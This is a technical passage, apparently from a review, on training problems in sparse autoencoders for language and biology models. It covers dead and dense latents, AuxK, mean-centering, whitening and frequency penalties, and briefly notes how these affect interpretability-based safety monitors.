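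For example, a TopK SAE with k = 1 might receive the input x = (2, 1). One latent has a pre-activation of 2 and outputs (2, 0), which leaves a residual r = (0, 1). A dead latent with decoder vector (0, 1) has a pre-activation of 0.2. The main pass keeps only the first latent, so the dead one gets no gradient. AuxK selects the dead latent to reconstruct r, which gives L_aux = (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 and, at a weight of 1/32, adds 0.02 to the total loss. The gradient raises the dead latent's pre-activation towards 1, where L_aux is zero.

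AuxK has now trained the latent to describe what the SAE leaves out, but its pre-activation of 1 is still lower than the first latent's 2, so it is not among the top k. It will become active again only on a token where its pre-activation is the larger of the two, such as x = (0, 1). On models with awkwardly shaped activations, this can leave many latents dead.

AuxK also selects only 512 dead latents per token. If 90% of 2 million latents are dead, a batch of 131,072 tokens allows about 67 million selections among 1.8 million latents, an average of 37 each. A latent whose pre-activation is always among the lowest may never be selected, and AuxK would then do no more to revive it than ordinary training does.

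AuxK is only partly responsible for the low death rates that Gao and colleagues report. They attribute most of the reduction to AuxK combined with initializing each encoder vector parallel to its decoder vector. In their tests on an SAE with 2 million latents, using either measure or both generally made the number of dead latents fall during training, after an early spike.

The histogram of their latents' firing frequencies has a single peak, without the ultralow-frequency cluster that Bricken and colleagues found. That is encouraging, although a count over 15 million tokens gives little information about latents that fire less than once in 10 million. The window for counting a latent as dead also sets a rough minimum frequency, since any latent that does not fire for 10 million tokens starts to receive AuxK updates.

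This floor matters for monitors of rare events, because a working latent for a very rare concept can look dead in such a window. Resampling would erase the latent at once. AuxK would gradually retrain it on whatever the SAE reconstructs poorly in ordinary text, until the concept appeared again and the latent fired. Either method could destroy a working detector, and the overall loss would hardly change.

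### Preventing deaths during training

Anthropic's April 2024 recipe left under 1% of latents dead without any revival method. It raises the sparsity penalty gradually and initializes the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent at first reads the same direction it writes. Gao and colleagues independently chose the same initialization.

The benefit is clearest at the first training step, when the SAE reconstructs almost nothing and the residual error is nearly the whole activation. A latent fires when the activation points along its encoder vector. If its decoder vector points the same way, firing immediately reduces the error, and the gradient tends to keep the latent active. If the decoder vector is random, firing increases the error about half the time, and training then lowers the latent's activation before it has learned anything. The sparsity penalty also lowers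 activations, so starting it at zero removes that pressure during this period.

The recipe also lets decoder vectors have any length and multiplies the penalty on each latent's value by that length, which Anthropic considers the most important change overall. The learning rate falls to zero over the last 20% of training. The encoder no longer subtracts the shared offset b. Anthropic had blamed that subtraction for the encoder direction common to the ultralow-frequency latents. Nobody tested each of these changes separately, so the low death rate cannot be credited to any one of them. The team was explicitly trying to lower the training loss, which it acknowledged was not its ultimate objective.

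In January 2025, Anthropic described a more direct measure for its JumpReLU SAEs, a small penalty on latents that do not fire:

L_P = λ_P × Σ ReLU(θ − f) × ‖d‖

The sum runs over all latents. For each one, θ is its threshold, f its value and d its decoder vector, and λ_P is 0.000003. Taken literally, this definition makes f zero for every inactive latent, so the penalty would work mainly by lowering the threshold. But Anthropic calls the penalty the "pre-act loss", which suggests that f is the pre-activation. In that case the penalty also raises the pre-activation until it reaches the threshold. Either way, it slightly pushes inactive latents towards firing.

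The coefficient is tiny because a typical latent is inactive on almost every token, so the penalty applies far more often than the sparsity penalty. It can still move a dead latent because Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. A small but consistent gradient can therefore have a large effect on a latent that receives no other gradient.

Anthropic combines this penalty with the starting offsets described earlier, which make about 10,000 latents fire on each token. In an SAE with 1 million latents, each one initially fires on about 1% of tokens and gets plenty of gradient while the sparsity penalty is still low. Anthropic found the new penalty extremely helpful against dead latents but gave no figures, and again had not tested all its choices separately.

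AuxK trains dead latents to reconstruct what the SAE is missing, whereas the pre-activation penalty only pushes them to fire. A latent revived by the penalty becomes useful only if the ordinary reconstruction loss then trains it to represent something.

### Death rates in 2026 experiments

*Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) tests how much current SAEs depend on AuxK by training SAEs without it on the open model Qwen3-8B. Each SAE had 16,384 latents and trained on 50 million tokens. The SAEs used BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that keeps the largest pre-activations across a batch, so some tokens can have more active latents than others.

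Naihin and Stambler compared the standard encoder with one that depends less on the length of the activation. With the standard encoder, between 61% and 83% of latents were dead. A standard pre-activation is the product of the encoder vector and the activation, so it doubles when the activation becomes twice as long. But Qwen3-8B rescales activations to a standard length before each layer uses them, so their original length has little effect on its predictions. Swapping the directions of random pairs of activations changed the predictions 219 times as much as swapping their lengths.

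Their cosine encoder computes

p = e^β × ‖x‖^a × cos(x, w) + c

where w is the latent's encoder vector, cos measures how closely x and w point the same way, and β, a and c are learned. With a = 1 this is the standard score up to a constant, and with a = 0 only direction counts. Suppose one activation has length 100 and a cosine of 0.1, and another has length 10 and a cosine of 0.9. Leaving out β and c, the standard scores are 10 and 9, so the long but poorly matched activation wins. With a = 0 the scores are 0.1 and 0.9, and the good match wins. When each latent could learn its own a, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

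| Layer of Qwen3-8B | Dead latents, standard encoder | Dead latents, cosine encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 61.0% | 41.1% |
| 18 | 82.8% | 72.4% |
| 27 | 78.3% | 28.1% |

On a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, the standard encoder left 54% to 69% of latents dead, while the cosine encoder left at most 0.1% dead. The way an SAE scores its inputs can therefore be a major cause of dead latents, but the results for layer 18 show that it is not the only one. At that layer, a version in which all latents shared a single value of *a* left 85.3% dead, slightly more than the standard encoder. In another comparison, tripling the number of latents in the standard SAE raised the dead share from 77.4% to 89.4%.

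Naihin and Stambler call these runs a stress test because developers normally use AuxK or an equivalent. In their main experiment, which used AuxK, at least 99% of latents were alive with either encoder.

AuxK does not always work this well. *SynthSAEBench* tested SAEs with 4,096 latents on artificial data containing 16,384 known concepts. One design, the Matryoshka SAE, reconstructs each activation several times, first with a small group of latents and then with larger groups that contain the earlier ones. This encourages the first latents to learn general concepts. Matryoshka SAEs gave the best latents overall, but their quality dropped when few latents could be active at once, apparently because of dead latents. *SynthSAEBench* added a separate auxiliary loss for each group, which reduced but did not eliminate dead latents.

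### Whether a revived latent is a useful one

Naihin and Stambler's main experiment gives reason to doubt that a live latent is a useful one. They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on 500 million tokens, using AuxK. The standard and cosine SAEs both had almost no dead latents and explained about 77% of the variance in the activations, so they looked alike on the usual metrics. For each of eight classification tasks, they then found the single latent in each SAE that best predicted the label. Average accuracy was 66.7% for the standard SAE and 81.3% for the cosine SAE.

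To find out why, they looked for pairs of latents, one from each SAE, that fired on similar tokens and wrote similar directions. Only 8,661 of the standard SAE's 64,450 live latents, or 13.4%, had such a partner. The other 55,789 fired mainly on the quarter of tokens with the longest activations, which accounted for 86% of their firings. When the researchers restricted both SAEs to the paired latents, the accuracy gap shrank from 14.9 points to 2.0. Most of the standard SAE's live latents therefore contributed almost nothing to these tasks.

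More than 13.4% of the latents may be useful. The figure counts a latent as meaningful only if the cosine SAE learned something similar, and eight tasks cover a small fraction of what a language model represents. A language model rated about 20% of the latents in each SAE as interpretable, based on whether a short description could predict when they fired. The standard SAE was also 3.5 points better at detecting sentiment. The cosine encoder lost its advantage in the deep layers of three models that normalise their activations differently.

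The experiment also does not show which latents AuxK revived. But most latents in the smaller SAEs died without AuxK, so it may have kept many of the live latents here from dying. If so, AuxK brought the share of dead latents close to zero while much of the SAE still tracked activation length.

Other comparisons suggest that the number of dead latents is a poor guide to quality. Gao and colleagues used resampling in their ReLU baselines, which had about as few dead latents as their TopK SAEs, or fewer, yet the TopK SAEs reconstructed activations better at the same sparsity. But Bricken and colleagues found that resampling added latents to the mostly interpretable group, so at least some revived latents probably learned real concepts. It is hard to say what share did, because all of these results compare whole SAEs.

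Even a latent that has learned a concept may not fire on the data being monitored. *Explanations that Transfer*, the study of medical search, trained an SAE with 3,072 latents on one collection of medical texts and tested descriptions of what its latents detect. A latent qualified for the test if it fired on at least five documents and five queries in the training collection and on at least one test text. On the training collection 2,379 latents qualified, compared with 1,779 to 2,336 on five other medical collections. The descriptions also became less reliable at predicting whether a latent would fire, with AUROC falling from 0.74 on the training collection to 0.64 on a set of nutrition questions.

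Researchers could test this more directly by recording which latents a repair revived and comparing them, at the end of training, with latents that had never died. They could remove each group in turn to see how much the reconstruction worsens, and check whether descriptions of the revived latents predict when they fire on new text. They could also measure how often a revived latent duplicates an existing one. For a safety monitor, the comparison should use text from deployment as well as training data, and include examples of the rare behavior the monitor is supposed to catch.

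## Why some models leave most latents dead from the start

With identical SAE settings, Simon and colleagues found almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. Layers of the same model can differ just as much. On ESM3, a protein model, more than 80% of latents were dead in early layers and under 20% in later ones. The researchers found that most latents were already dead before training began. They had first suspected that unusual activations corrupted the gradients and slowly broke the SAE.

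### How a constant input silences latents

In layers with many dead latents, a few entries of the activation are large on every token and barely vary. Suppose an activation has 1,000 entries, where one is always close to 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A new SAE has random encoder vectors of length 1 and offsets of zero. If a latent has a weight of 0.01 on the large entry, that entry adds 10 to its pre-activation on every token, while the others together typically add or subtract about 1, so the latent fires on every token. If the weight is −0.01 instead, the latent never fires. Only latents with a weight very close to zero on that entry respond to the content of the input.

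More generally, let μ be the mean activation and e a latent's encoder vector. The pre-activation splits into two terms:

p = e·μ + e·(x − μ)

The term e·μ is the shift, which is the same on every token. The term e·(x − μ) is the signal, which varies with the input. Simon and colleagues measure the balance between them with

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where σ lists the standard deviation of each entry. In the example above, γ is about 32.

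They rescale all activations to the same length before measuring γ. In a new SAE, an activation's length does not change the ranking of its pre-activations, so it doesn't affect which latents reach the top k. But large differences in length inflate σ and make the measured γ too small. On DINOv3-7B, a vision model, skipping this step reversed the result, so that layers with higher γ appeared to have fewer dead latents.

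In Anthropic's explanation of the ultralow-frequency cluster, training gave failing latents negative weights on nearly constant inputs. Here, the random starting weights are enough.

### Two formulas for the dead share

A dead latent is "stuck" if its pre-activation is negative on every token, and "outranked" if its pre-activation is positive on some tokens but never among the k largest. Simon and colleagues used γ to derive the share of latents that are dead at initialization, assuming the signals are normally distributed.

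Across latents, the shift has a standard deviation of about ‖μ‖/√d, where d is the number of entries in the activation. The signal has a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d. Over N tokens, a latent's largest signal is about C standard deviations, with C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N), where Φ(t) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below t. For N = 100,000, C is 4.26. A latent is stuck if its shift is so negative that even its largest signal cannot raise it above zero, which gives

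share stuck = Φ(−C/γ)

The √d cancels, so the formula works for models of any width.

In a TopK SAE with high γ, the k latents with the largest shifts win on nearly every token. The others have to reach the level that only a share k/n of shifts exceed, where n is the number of latents. That level is t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n) standard deviations above zero, so

share dead, stuck or outranked = Φ(t − C/γ)

For k = 64 and n = 8,192, t is 2.42. At γ = 5, C/γ is 0.85, so the formulas give Φ(−0.85) ≈ 20% and Φ(1.57) ≈ 94%.

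| γ | Stuck below zero | Dead in total | Live latents out of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 94% | about 480 |
| 15 | 39% | 98% | about 130 |
| 50 | 47% | 99.0% | about 80 |
| No limit | 50% | 99.2% | 64 |

At most half of the latents can be stuck, because a random encoder vector is as likely to point away from the mean as toward it. At high γ, many of the surviving latents fire on almost every token, which is a separate problem.

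The counting window matters much less here than for rare concepts. Checking a million tokens instead of 100,000 raises C only to 4.75 and lowers the stuck share at γ = 5 from 20% to 17%.

### The test on 454 layers

On artificial data, the dead share rose steadily with γ, whether the researchers changed the mean or the variation around it. They then measured γ and the dead share of untrained SAEs at 454 layers of 19 language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation between the two was 0.82 for stuck latents and 0.89 for latents that never reached the top k. A value of 1 would mean that the layers had the same order by γ and by dead share. Because the researchers fitted nothing to the data, this is strong support for the mechanism, although layers from the same model are not independent tests.

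The formula for stuck latents overestimates their share on some layers. Some ESM3 layers had 5% to 15% fewer stuck latents than predicted because their signals reached more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. At one layer, a latent's largest signal was typically 8 standard deviations, compared with 4.3 under a normal distribution. Peaks this large bring even a latent with a fairly negative shift above zero. The formulas also describe only the start of training, and the number of latents still dead at the end depends on how quickly they recover.

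### Two speeds of recovery

In artificial data with γ = 20, most outranked latents recovered within about 200,000 training steps. The live latents closest to the mean first grew until they could reconstruct it, then shrank. This lowered the value that a latent needed to reach the top k, so the outranked latents began to fire.

Stuck latents recovered much more slowly because their recovery depends on the shared offset b, which the SAE subtracts from every activation before encoding. As b approaches the mean activation, the shift disappears. When the researchers froze b, outranked latents recovered almost as before, but stuck latents never recovered. When b was trained, it reached about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps at γ of 5 or less. After 2 million steps, it had reached about 90% at γ = 20, but only 50% to 70% at γ of 30 or more. In the runs with γ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of latents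 were still dead after about 8 billion tokens.

Live latents learn to reconstruct the mean first, so b has little residual error to learn from and learns slowly. This happens because an encoder vector's gradient contains the activation itself and therefore grows with the mean, while the gradient for b does not. With all latents frozen, b reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps, but in normal training it had reached only 87% after a million.

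Recovery time also depends on the absolute size of the mean. AlphaFold3 and one ESM3 layer both had γ of about 15 and started with about 98% of latents dead. But the mean activation had a length of about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and 500 in ESM3. After the same amount of training, 98% were still dead on AlphaFold3 and 83% on ESM3. (The 98% is well above the 72% in the headline comparison, so AlphaFold3's result probably depends on the training run as well.)

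AuxK, the extra loss that trains dead latents on the residual error, does little for stuck latents. In this setup it applies ReLU first, so a latent with a negative pre-activation gets no gradient from it. AuxK mainly helps by keeping other latents from becoming stuck. When the live latents shrink, some latents' pre-activations fall below zero. At γ = 20, these new deaths cancelled about half of the recoveries among outranked latents, and at γ = 30 they cancelled nearly all of them. AuxK gives outranked latents a gradient that helps them stay positive, which prevented almost all such deaths up to γ = 20 but not at γ = 30. At high γ, most stuck latents have been stuck since initialization, so AuxK has less to prevent.

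Long training can still reduce the share of dead latents. In one artificial test with γ = 40, AuxK brought it close to zero, but only after about 800,000 steps. In another set of tests at the same γ, AuxK left more than 84% of latents dead at every learning rate except the highest.

Ghost gradients did not fix these dead latents either. Simon and colleagues suspect that the exponential in that method is too small when a latent's pre-activation is far below zero. At −10, for example, it is about 0.00005.

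### Mean-centering

The direct fix is mean-centering, which sets b to the mean activation before training. This removes the shift from every latent and adds no computation when the SAE runs, because the SAE subtracts b anyway. Before training, mean-centering reduced the share of dead latents from 83% to almost none on ESM3, and from 98% to fewer than 5% on AlphaFold3. At a middle layer of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of ordinary training, compared with about 25% with AuxK and almost none with mean-centering.

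The centered SAEs also detected more known biological concepts. Simon and colleagues took 187 concepts from a protein database and counted those that at least one latent detected with an F1 score above 0.7. F1 is high only if a latent finds most cases of a concept and produces few false positives.

| Latents in the SAE | Concepts found without centering | Concepts found with centering |
|---|---|---|
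| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

A centered SAE with 2,048 latents found more concepts than an uncentered one four times its size. Much of this advantage may come from having more live latents. In a related experiment without centering, only about 1,400 of 8,192 latents were alive. The smallest centered SAE would have more than that if nearly all of its latents were alive. The researchers chose the 187 concepts from a list of 833 because SAE latents had already detected them moderately well in another protein model, so the test provides little evidence about concepts that are harder to detect.

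Reducing the number of dead latents did not always improve the SAE. Rescaling ESM3's activations to a standard length, without centering them, reduced the share of dead latents to about 20%, but the SAE then found fewer concepts than with unmodified activations.

The ordinary mean can be a poor center when a few tokens have extreme activations. For the numbers 0, 0, 0, 0 and 100, the mean is 20, far from every value, while the median is 0. Simon and colleagues therefore use the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all activations. The choice made little difference on 15 of their 19 models. But at one layer of ModernBERT, a language model, 55% of latents were dead at initialization without centering, 89% with the ordinary mean and none with the geometric median.

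Bricken et al. and Gao et al. centered activations, but Anthropic's April 2024 recipe did not. The starting offsets in Anthropic's 2025 recipe partly compensate for this, because they are set to make each latent fire at a target rate, which requires accounting for the mean activation.

### Low-rank activations and whitening

Simon and colleagues found that centering did not eliminate dead latents on Evo1, a model of DNA sequences. It reduced the dead share at initialization only from 96% to 73%, and about 58% of latents were still dead after training. All of the remaining dead latents were outranked rather than stuck. These results contradict their summary for general readers, which says that centering eliminated dead latents in every model they tested.

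Most latents start dead on Evo1 because its activations vary in very few directions. Only 4 of 4,096 principal components, the independent directions along which activations vary, account for 99% of the variance. Suppose that a centered activation has two entries with standard deviations of 50 and 1, and that latents A and B have encoder vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). On the activation (50, 2), A has a pre-activation of 50 and B has one of 31.6. B's pre-activation can exceed A's only when the first entry is close to zero or negative, and even then one of the thousands of other latents may have a higher pre-activation than B.

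Whitening removes this imbalance by giving every principal component the same variance:

x_white = Λ^(−1/2) Vᵀ (x − μ)

Here the columns of V are the principal components and Λ holds their variances. In the example, whitening turns (50, 2) into (1, 2). A's pre-activation is now 1 and B's is 2.2, so B wins. Whitening left no dead latents at initialization on any model in the suite. Partial whitening was enough for Evo1, where the dead share also reached zero when the researchers raised each variance to the power 0.4. That would shrink a 1,000-fold difference in variance to about 16-fold.

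Whitening makes an SAE worse at reconstructing the original activations. If the SAE computes its loss on whitened activations, an error in a direction in which the original activations hardly varied counts as much as one in a dominant direction, and some of those weak directions may be noise. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, undo the whitening before computing the loss, but on two language models it still lowered the variance that the SAEs explained by about 4 percentage points on average. Whitening also raised accuracy on a set of classification tasks from about 75% to 81%, using the single best latent for each task, so it may still be a good choice for a monitor that relies on individual latents.

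Developers can look for low-rank activations before training by computing the effective rank. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of variance along each principal component, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four equal shares give an effective rank of 4, while shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 1.2. Simon and colleagues recommend whitening when the effective rank is below about 2% of the activation's width. This threshold seems to be a warning rather than a firm rule, because three of the eight models in their table whose worst layer fell below it had less than 3% of latents dead after centering. The other five still had 21% to 73% dead.

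### Attention outputs

Low rank also affects SAEs trained on language models, depending on which activation they read. The SAEs discussed so far mostly read the residual stream, the running activation that each layer passes to the next. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, studied the attention output, which a layer adds to that stream after gathering information from other tokens. The attention output's effective rank was about 60% of its width, compared with about 90% for the residual stream. These percentages are not comparable with those of Simon and colleagues, because Wang and colleagues calculate effective rank from shares of standard deviation instead of variance, which gives higher values (2.2 instead of 1.2 in the example above).

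On Llama-3.1-8B, TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents and k = 64 had these dead shares after training:

| Layer | Attention output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 75.7% | 0.06% |
| 15 | 54.7% | 8.0% |
| 23 | 56.7% | 0.09% |

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Active Subspace Initialization, changes the starting weights and leaves the activations alone. It places each latent's initial vectors within the 768 highest-variance directions of the 4,096 in the activation space. With k = 50 at layer 15, the average number of dead latents was 16,144 without treatment, 55 with AuxK and 4 with the new initialization. Starting in 768 random directions made the results worse, so the choice of directions matters. They nevertheless call the causal link between low rank and dead latents unresolved.

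With 1 million latents, the new initialization left more of them dead than AuxK did but reconstructed activations better. Wang and colleagues conclude that the latents AuxK revived contributed little. They also replaced Adam with SparseAdam to bring the dead share from 87% to below 1% at this size. Adam can keep outdated running averages for a silent latent, and if the latent fires briefly, the resulting update may be large enough to silence it again. SparseAdam updates those averages only when the latent has a gradient.

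Evo1 is too extreme a case for this initialization, which worked there only when all latents started in the same one or two directions. Starting them that way defeats the purpose of a large dictionary.

Preventing dead latents at the start of training does not stop latents from dying later. In one centered ReLU SAE that began with no dead latents, a strong L1 penalty killed about 80% of the latents. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* also focuses on latents that die in SAEs with an L1 penalty.

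### What this means for language models

The worst cases came from biology and vision models. Simon and colleagues could avoid dead latents on every language model in their suite, so the 72% dead on AlphaFold3 is not a forecast for a chatbot's monitor. Language models can still start with many dead latents. At one GPT-2 layer, 33% were dead at initialization, but centering brought that to zero.

However, the evidence covers only small language models. The language models the team used were GPT-2, Pythia-410M and ModernBERT-Large, which have roughly 400 million parameters or fewer. SAEs trained on larger models can still have many dead latents, as Naihin and Stambler found on Qwen3-8B without AuxK. In the Llama experiments, even the SAE trained on the residual stream at layer 15 had 46% dead latents when k was 32.

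Larger language models also have massive activations, which are extreme values on a few tokens rather than constant values on all of them. Delisle and Tan (*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) found that a single direction held 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. Their SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents were at least slightly aligned with the dominant direction, so almost none were left to represent anything else.

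Delisle and Tan removed that direction before the SAE and added it back afterwards. On Qwen-2.5-7B, this lowered the error in all other directions by 38%. Whitening lowered that error by 39% but increased the total error to 2.4 times its original value. A developer who judged the two repairs by total error alone would reject whitening, even though it reconstructed the other directions slightly better.

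## Latents that fire too often

A dense latent, one that fires on more than about 10% of tokens, is a poor alarm because it is active on so much ordinary text. Some latents fire on almost every token because the activations contain a large constant offset, which centering removes. But dense latents also appear in SAEs without this problem, and researchers disagree about whether they are faults that training should prevent or reflect something the model represents on a large share of tokens.

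### Why an L0 penalty allows dense latents

The firing frequencies of all latents add up to L0. With fᵢ for the frequency of latent i and n for the number of latents,

L0 = Σ fᵢ = n × (average frequency)

An L0 penalty is λ times the sum of the latents' firing frequencies. Smith and colleagues point out that it therefore controls the average frequency but not how much individual latents vary around it. The same is true of TopK, where k fixes the sum.

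Two SAEs with 10,000 latents each can have the same L0 and very different histograms:

| SAE | Latents | Frequency of each | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 0.5% | 50 |
| B | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| B | 9,900 | about 0.2% | 20 |

Both SAEs have an L0 of 50 and the same penalty, 50λ, so their losses can differ only in reconstruction error. If a few latents lower that error by firing constantly, the loss adds no extra penalty to discourage them. On an average token in SAE B, 30 of the 50 active latents come from the 100 dense ones, and the other 20 come from the remaining 9,900.

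A high k makes dense latents more likely. Gao and colleagues note that an SAE could learn the k directions that explain the most variance, much like principal components. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 entries, so they looked for such solutions there by measuring the average frequency of the 768 densest latents. Many dense latents appeared once k reached about 256, especially at k = 512. At k = 512, adding latents reduced the error much less, and the latents seemed noticeably harder to interpret.

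A latent cannot be negative, so each principal component needs one latent for its positive values and another for its negative ones. Covering 512 components therefore takes 1,024 latents, each firing on roughly half of all tokens, with 512 active at a time. An SAE with 2,048 latents has enough for this solution, and with 512 of them active on each token, the average latent has to fire on 25% of tokens anyway.

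### Evidence for a real signal

The densest latents tend to track the same things in different SAEs. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 small in different ways, and the two densest latents always tracked position in the text. One was more active later in the text and fired on about 40% of tokens, while the other was more active near the beginning and fired on about 35%. The third densest always marked the first token, and another common latent responded to repetitive sequences such as lists of dates.

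Sun and colleagues tested more directly whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the language model. They trained an SAE on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, identified the directions that its dense latents span, and removed them from the activations. They then trained a new SAE on what was left. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with the directions of an equal number of non-dense latents. The new SAE had almost no dense latents, while the comparison SAE still had many. The result was the same for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

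If training produced dense latents from any data, the new SAE should have formed them from the remaining directions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that dense latents depend on something in the activations. It does not show that the language model uses the removed directions, or that each dense latent represents one thing. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse concepts. The last layer is also unusual, because the number of dense latents rises in the model's last two layers.

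### Why dense latents come in opposite pairs

Many dense latents have a partner that points in nearly the opposite direction. Sun and colleagues measure this with a score for each latent i:

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

Here e and d are the encoder and decoder vectors. If the two cosines are −0.97 and −0.96, the score is 0.93. Two nearly identical latents would also score high, but the researchers found high scores only when both cosines were close to −1. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern held on GPT-2 and Gemma 2, with both TopK and JumpReLU.

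Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, explains the pairs by solving the case of an SAE that encodes a single number under an L1 penalty. When the penalty is weak, the SAE rebuilds the number almost exactly, so its latents must cover the distance between each value and the shared offset b. The total distance is smallest when b is the median.

Suppose the number takes the values 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 on five tokens. With b = 0, one latent can represent all five values, and its activations add up to 20. With b = 4, the median, one latent represents 6 and 8 and an opposite one represents 0 and 2. Their activations add up to 12, so the pair is better. If the values are 0, 0, 0, 6 and 8, the median is 0 and a single latent is best. Dorrell's rule is that a variable gets one latent if it is active less than half the time and an opposite pair if it is active more often. Because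 a pair splits the values at the median, neither member fires on more than half of the tokens.

Gao and colleagues suspected that opposite pairs were a symptom of poor optimization, with one latent cancelling the other's false activations. According to Dorrell's result, a perfectly optimized SAE would also form pairs. The SAE's objective would then cause the split, even if the underlying variable came from the language model. But the proof covers only one isolated variable and an L1 penalty, so poor optimization could still explain particular pairs in a TopK SAE.

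### What the dense latents track

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into six classes, using an automated test for each:

| Class | What the latents track | Test | Where they appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance stronger than 0.4 | Sentence and paragraph mainly before layer 10, text throughout |
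| Context-binding | The current topic within one text | Steering changes the topic as predicted in over 75% of cases | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | Over 20% of the encoder vector's length in the 10 weakest output directions | Mainly the last layers |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90% of the 100 tokens most promoted or suppressed share a first letter | Last layer |
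| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | AUROC above 0.75 for predicting when the latent fires | Early layers |
| PCA | The first principal component | Cosine above 0.75 | Usually one pair per layer |

These classes cover less than half of the dense latents. The cutoffs are also somewhat arbitrary, and some latents pass more than one test.

The nullspace latents seemed uninterpretable from the text they fired on. Because earlier work had linked similar directions to the model's confidence, Sun and colleagues replaced the activation's component along each latent's decoder vector with a constant and measured the entropy of the model's predictions. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Replacing the component along one pair's direction lowered the entropy far more than doing the same for randomly chosen directions.

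This probably works through the model's final rescaling step, which brings every activation to a standard length. Suppose an activation has a useful component of 3 and a component of 4 in a direction that has no direct effect on the output. Its length is 5, so rescaling it to length 1 shrinks the useful component to 0.6. Without the second component, the useful one would be rescaled to 1, making the prediction more confident. When the researchers froze the scaling factor, the effect on entropy became much smaller, as expected under this explanation. Some other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy.

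The context-binding latents fired on long stretches of text about one topic, but the topic changed from text to text. One pair of opposite latents seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues had the model continue a text normally, then again while they pushed its activations towards one latent or the other. Another language model judged whether each continuation was more like the earlier passages where one latent fired or those where the other did. For several pairs, most changes in topic went in the predicted direction.

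When the judge instead compared the continuations with passages from other documents, it could not tell in 53% to 80% of cases, up from 2% to 5%. Each pair may store whichever topic is currently active, but Sun and colleagues cannot rule out that it represents a general property too abstract to name. Either way, a label based on one document would mislead a reviewer reading another.

### Evidence that dense latents are a nuisance

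Smith and colleagues trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on a chat version of Gemma 2 9B and scored how interpretable the latents were. A language model described each latent from examples and then used the description to predict how strongly it would fire on new text. The score was the rank correlation between predicted and actual strengths. Latents that fired more often tended to score lower, at every level of sparsity.

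Anthropic had met the same problem in 2024 while trying to stop the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. It replaced the L1 penalty on a latent's value z with

(A/B) × tanh(Bz)

This penalty rises with slope A near zero and then flattens. With A = 0.1 and B = 1, a value of 0.1 adds about 0.01 to the loss, as it would under an L1 penalty with λ = 0.1. A value of 5 adds 0.1, compared with 0.5 under L1, so the penalty does little to shrink strong latents.

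At the same L0, the new SAEs reconstructed more of the information the language model uses, often much more, but their latents were much harder to interpret. Anthropic traced this to many more high-frequency latents, the densest of which fired on over 10% of tokens. Changing both parameters and the architecture did not help. One explanation is that L1 keeps frequencies down by penalizing strong activations. The simplest form of this explanation predicts that a large enough tanh penalty would also remove the dense latents, but it did not.

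But low interpretability scores cannot settle the dispute. A latent that regulates the model's confidence or stores the current topic would also score badly, because its role is hard to see in examples of text. The scores do show that most dense latents are of little help to people reading a list of active latents.

### Penalizing frequency directly

Smith and colleagues changed the sparsity penalty so that it depends on the spread of frequencies as well as their average. They kept the L0 term and added one that grows with the square of each latent's frequency:

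penalty = λ Σ fᵢ (1 + fᵢ/f₀)

The constant f₀ sets the frequency at which the squared term becomes as large as the L0 term. The cost of firing slightly more often is the slope of the penalty:

λ (1 + 2fᵢ/f₀)

With f₀ = 10%, this is 1.02λ for a latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens and 7λ for one that fires on 30%. Rare latents therefore train almost as before, while each firing of a dense latent must reduce the error much more to offset its penalty. In the earlier example, the penalty is now 52.5λ for SAE A and about 140λ for SAE B.

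Keeping the L0 term alongside the penalty on squared frequencies prevents training from removing rare latents along with the dense ones. Penalizing squared frequencies alone would be simpler, but rare latents could then fire more often with almost no increase in the penalty.

The new penalty largely eliminated dense latents without noticeably changing the rest of the histogram. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard L0 penalty at the same sparsity, but competitive with TopK. When Smith and colleagues weighted interpretability scores by frequency, the new SAEs tended to score higher than standard JumpReLU SAEs.

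They were nevertheless unsure that this was an improvement. They worried that training might split each dense latent into several less frequent ones that are just as obscure. Such a split would lower the penalty. With f₀ = 10%, one latent that fires on 30% of tokens incurs a penalty of 1.2λ. Four latents that each fire on a different quarter of those tokens incur about 0.53λ in total, even if they write the same direction as before. None of them would cross the 10% line, so the SAE would appear free of dense latents. If training split 100 dense latents in this way, the resulting 400 could easily go unnoticed in a histogram of about 131,000 latents.

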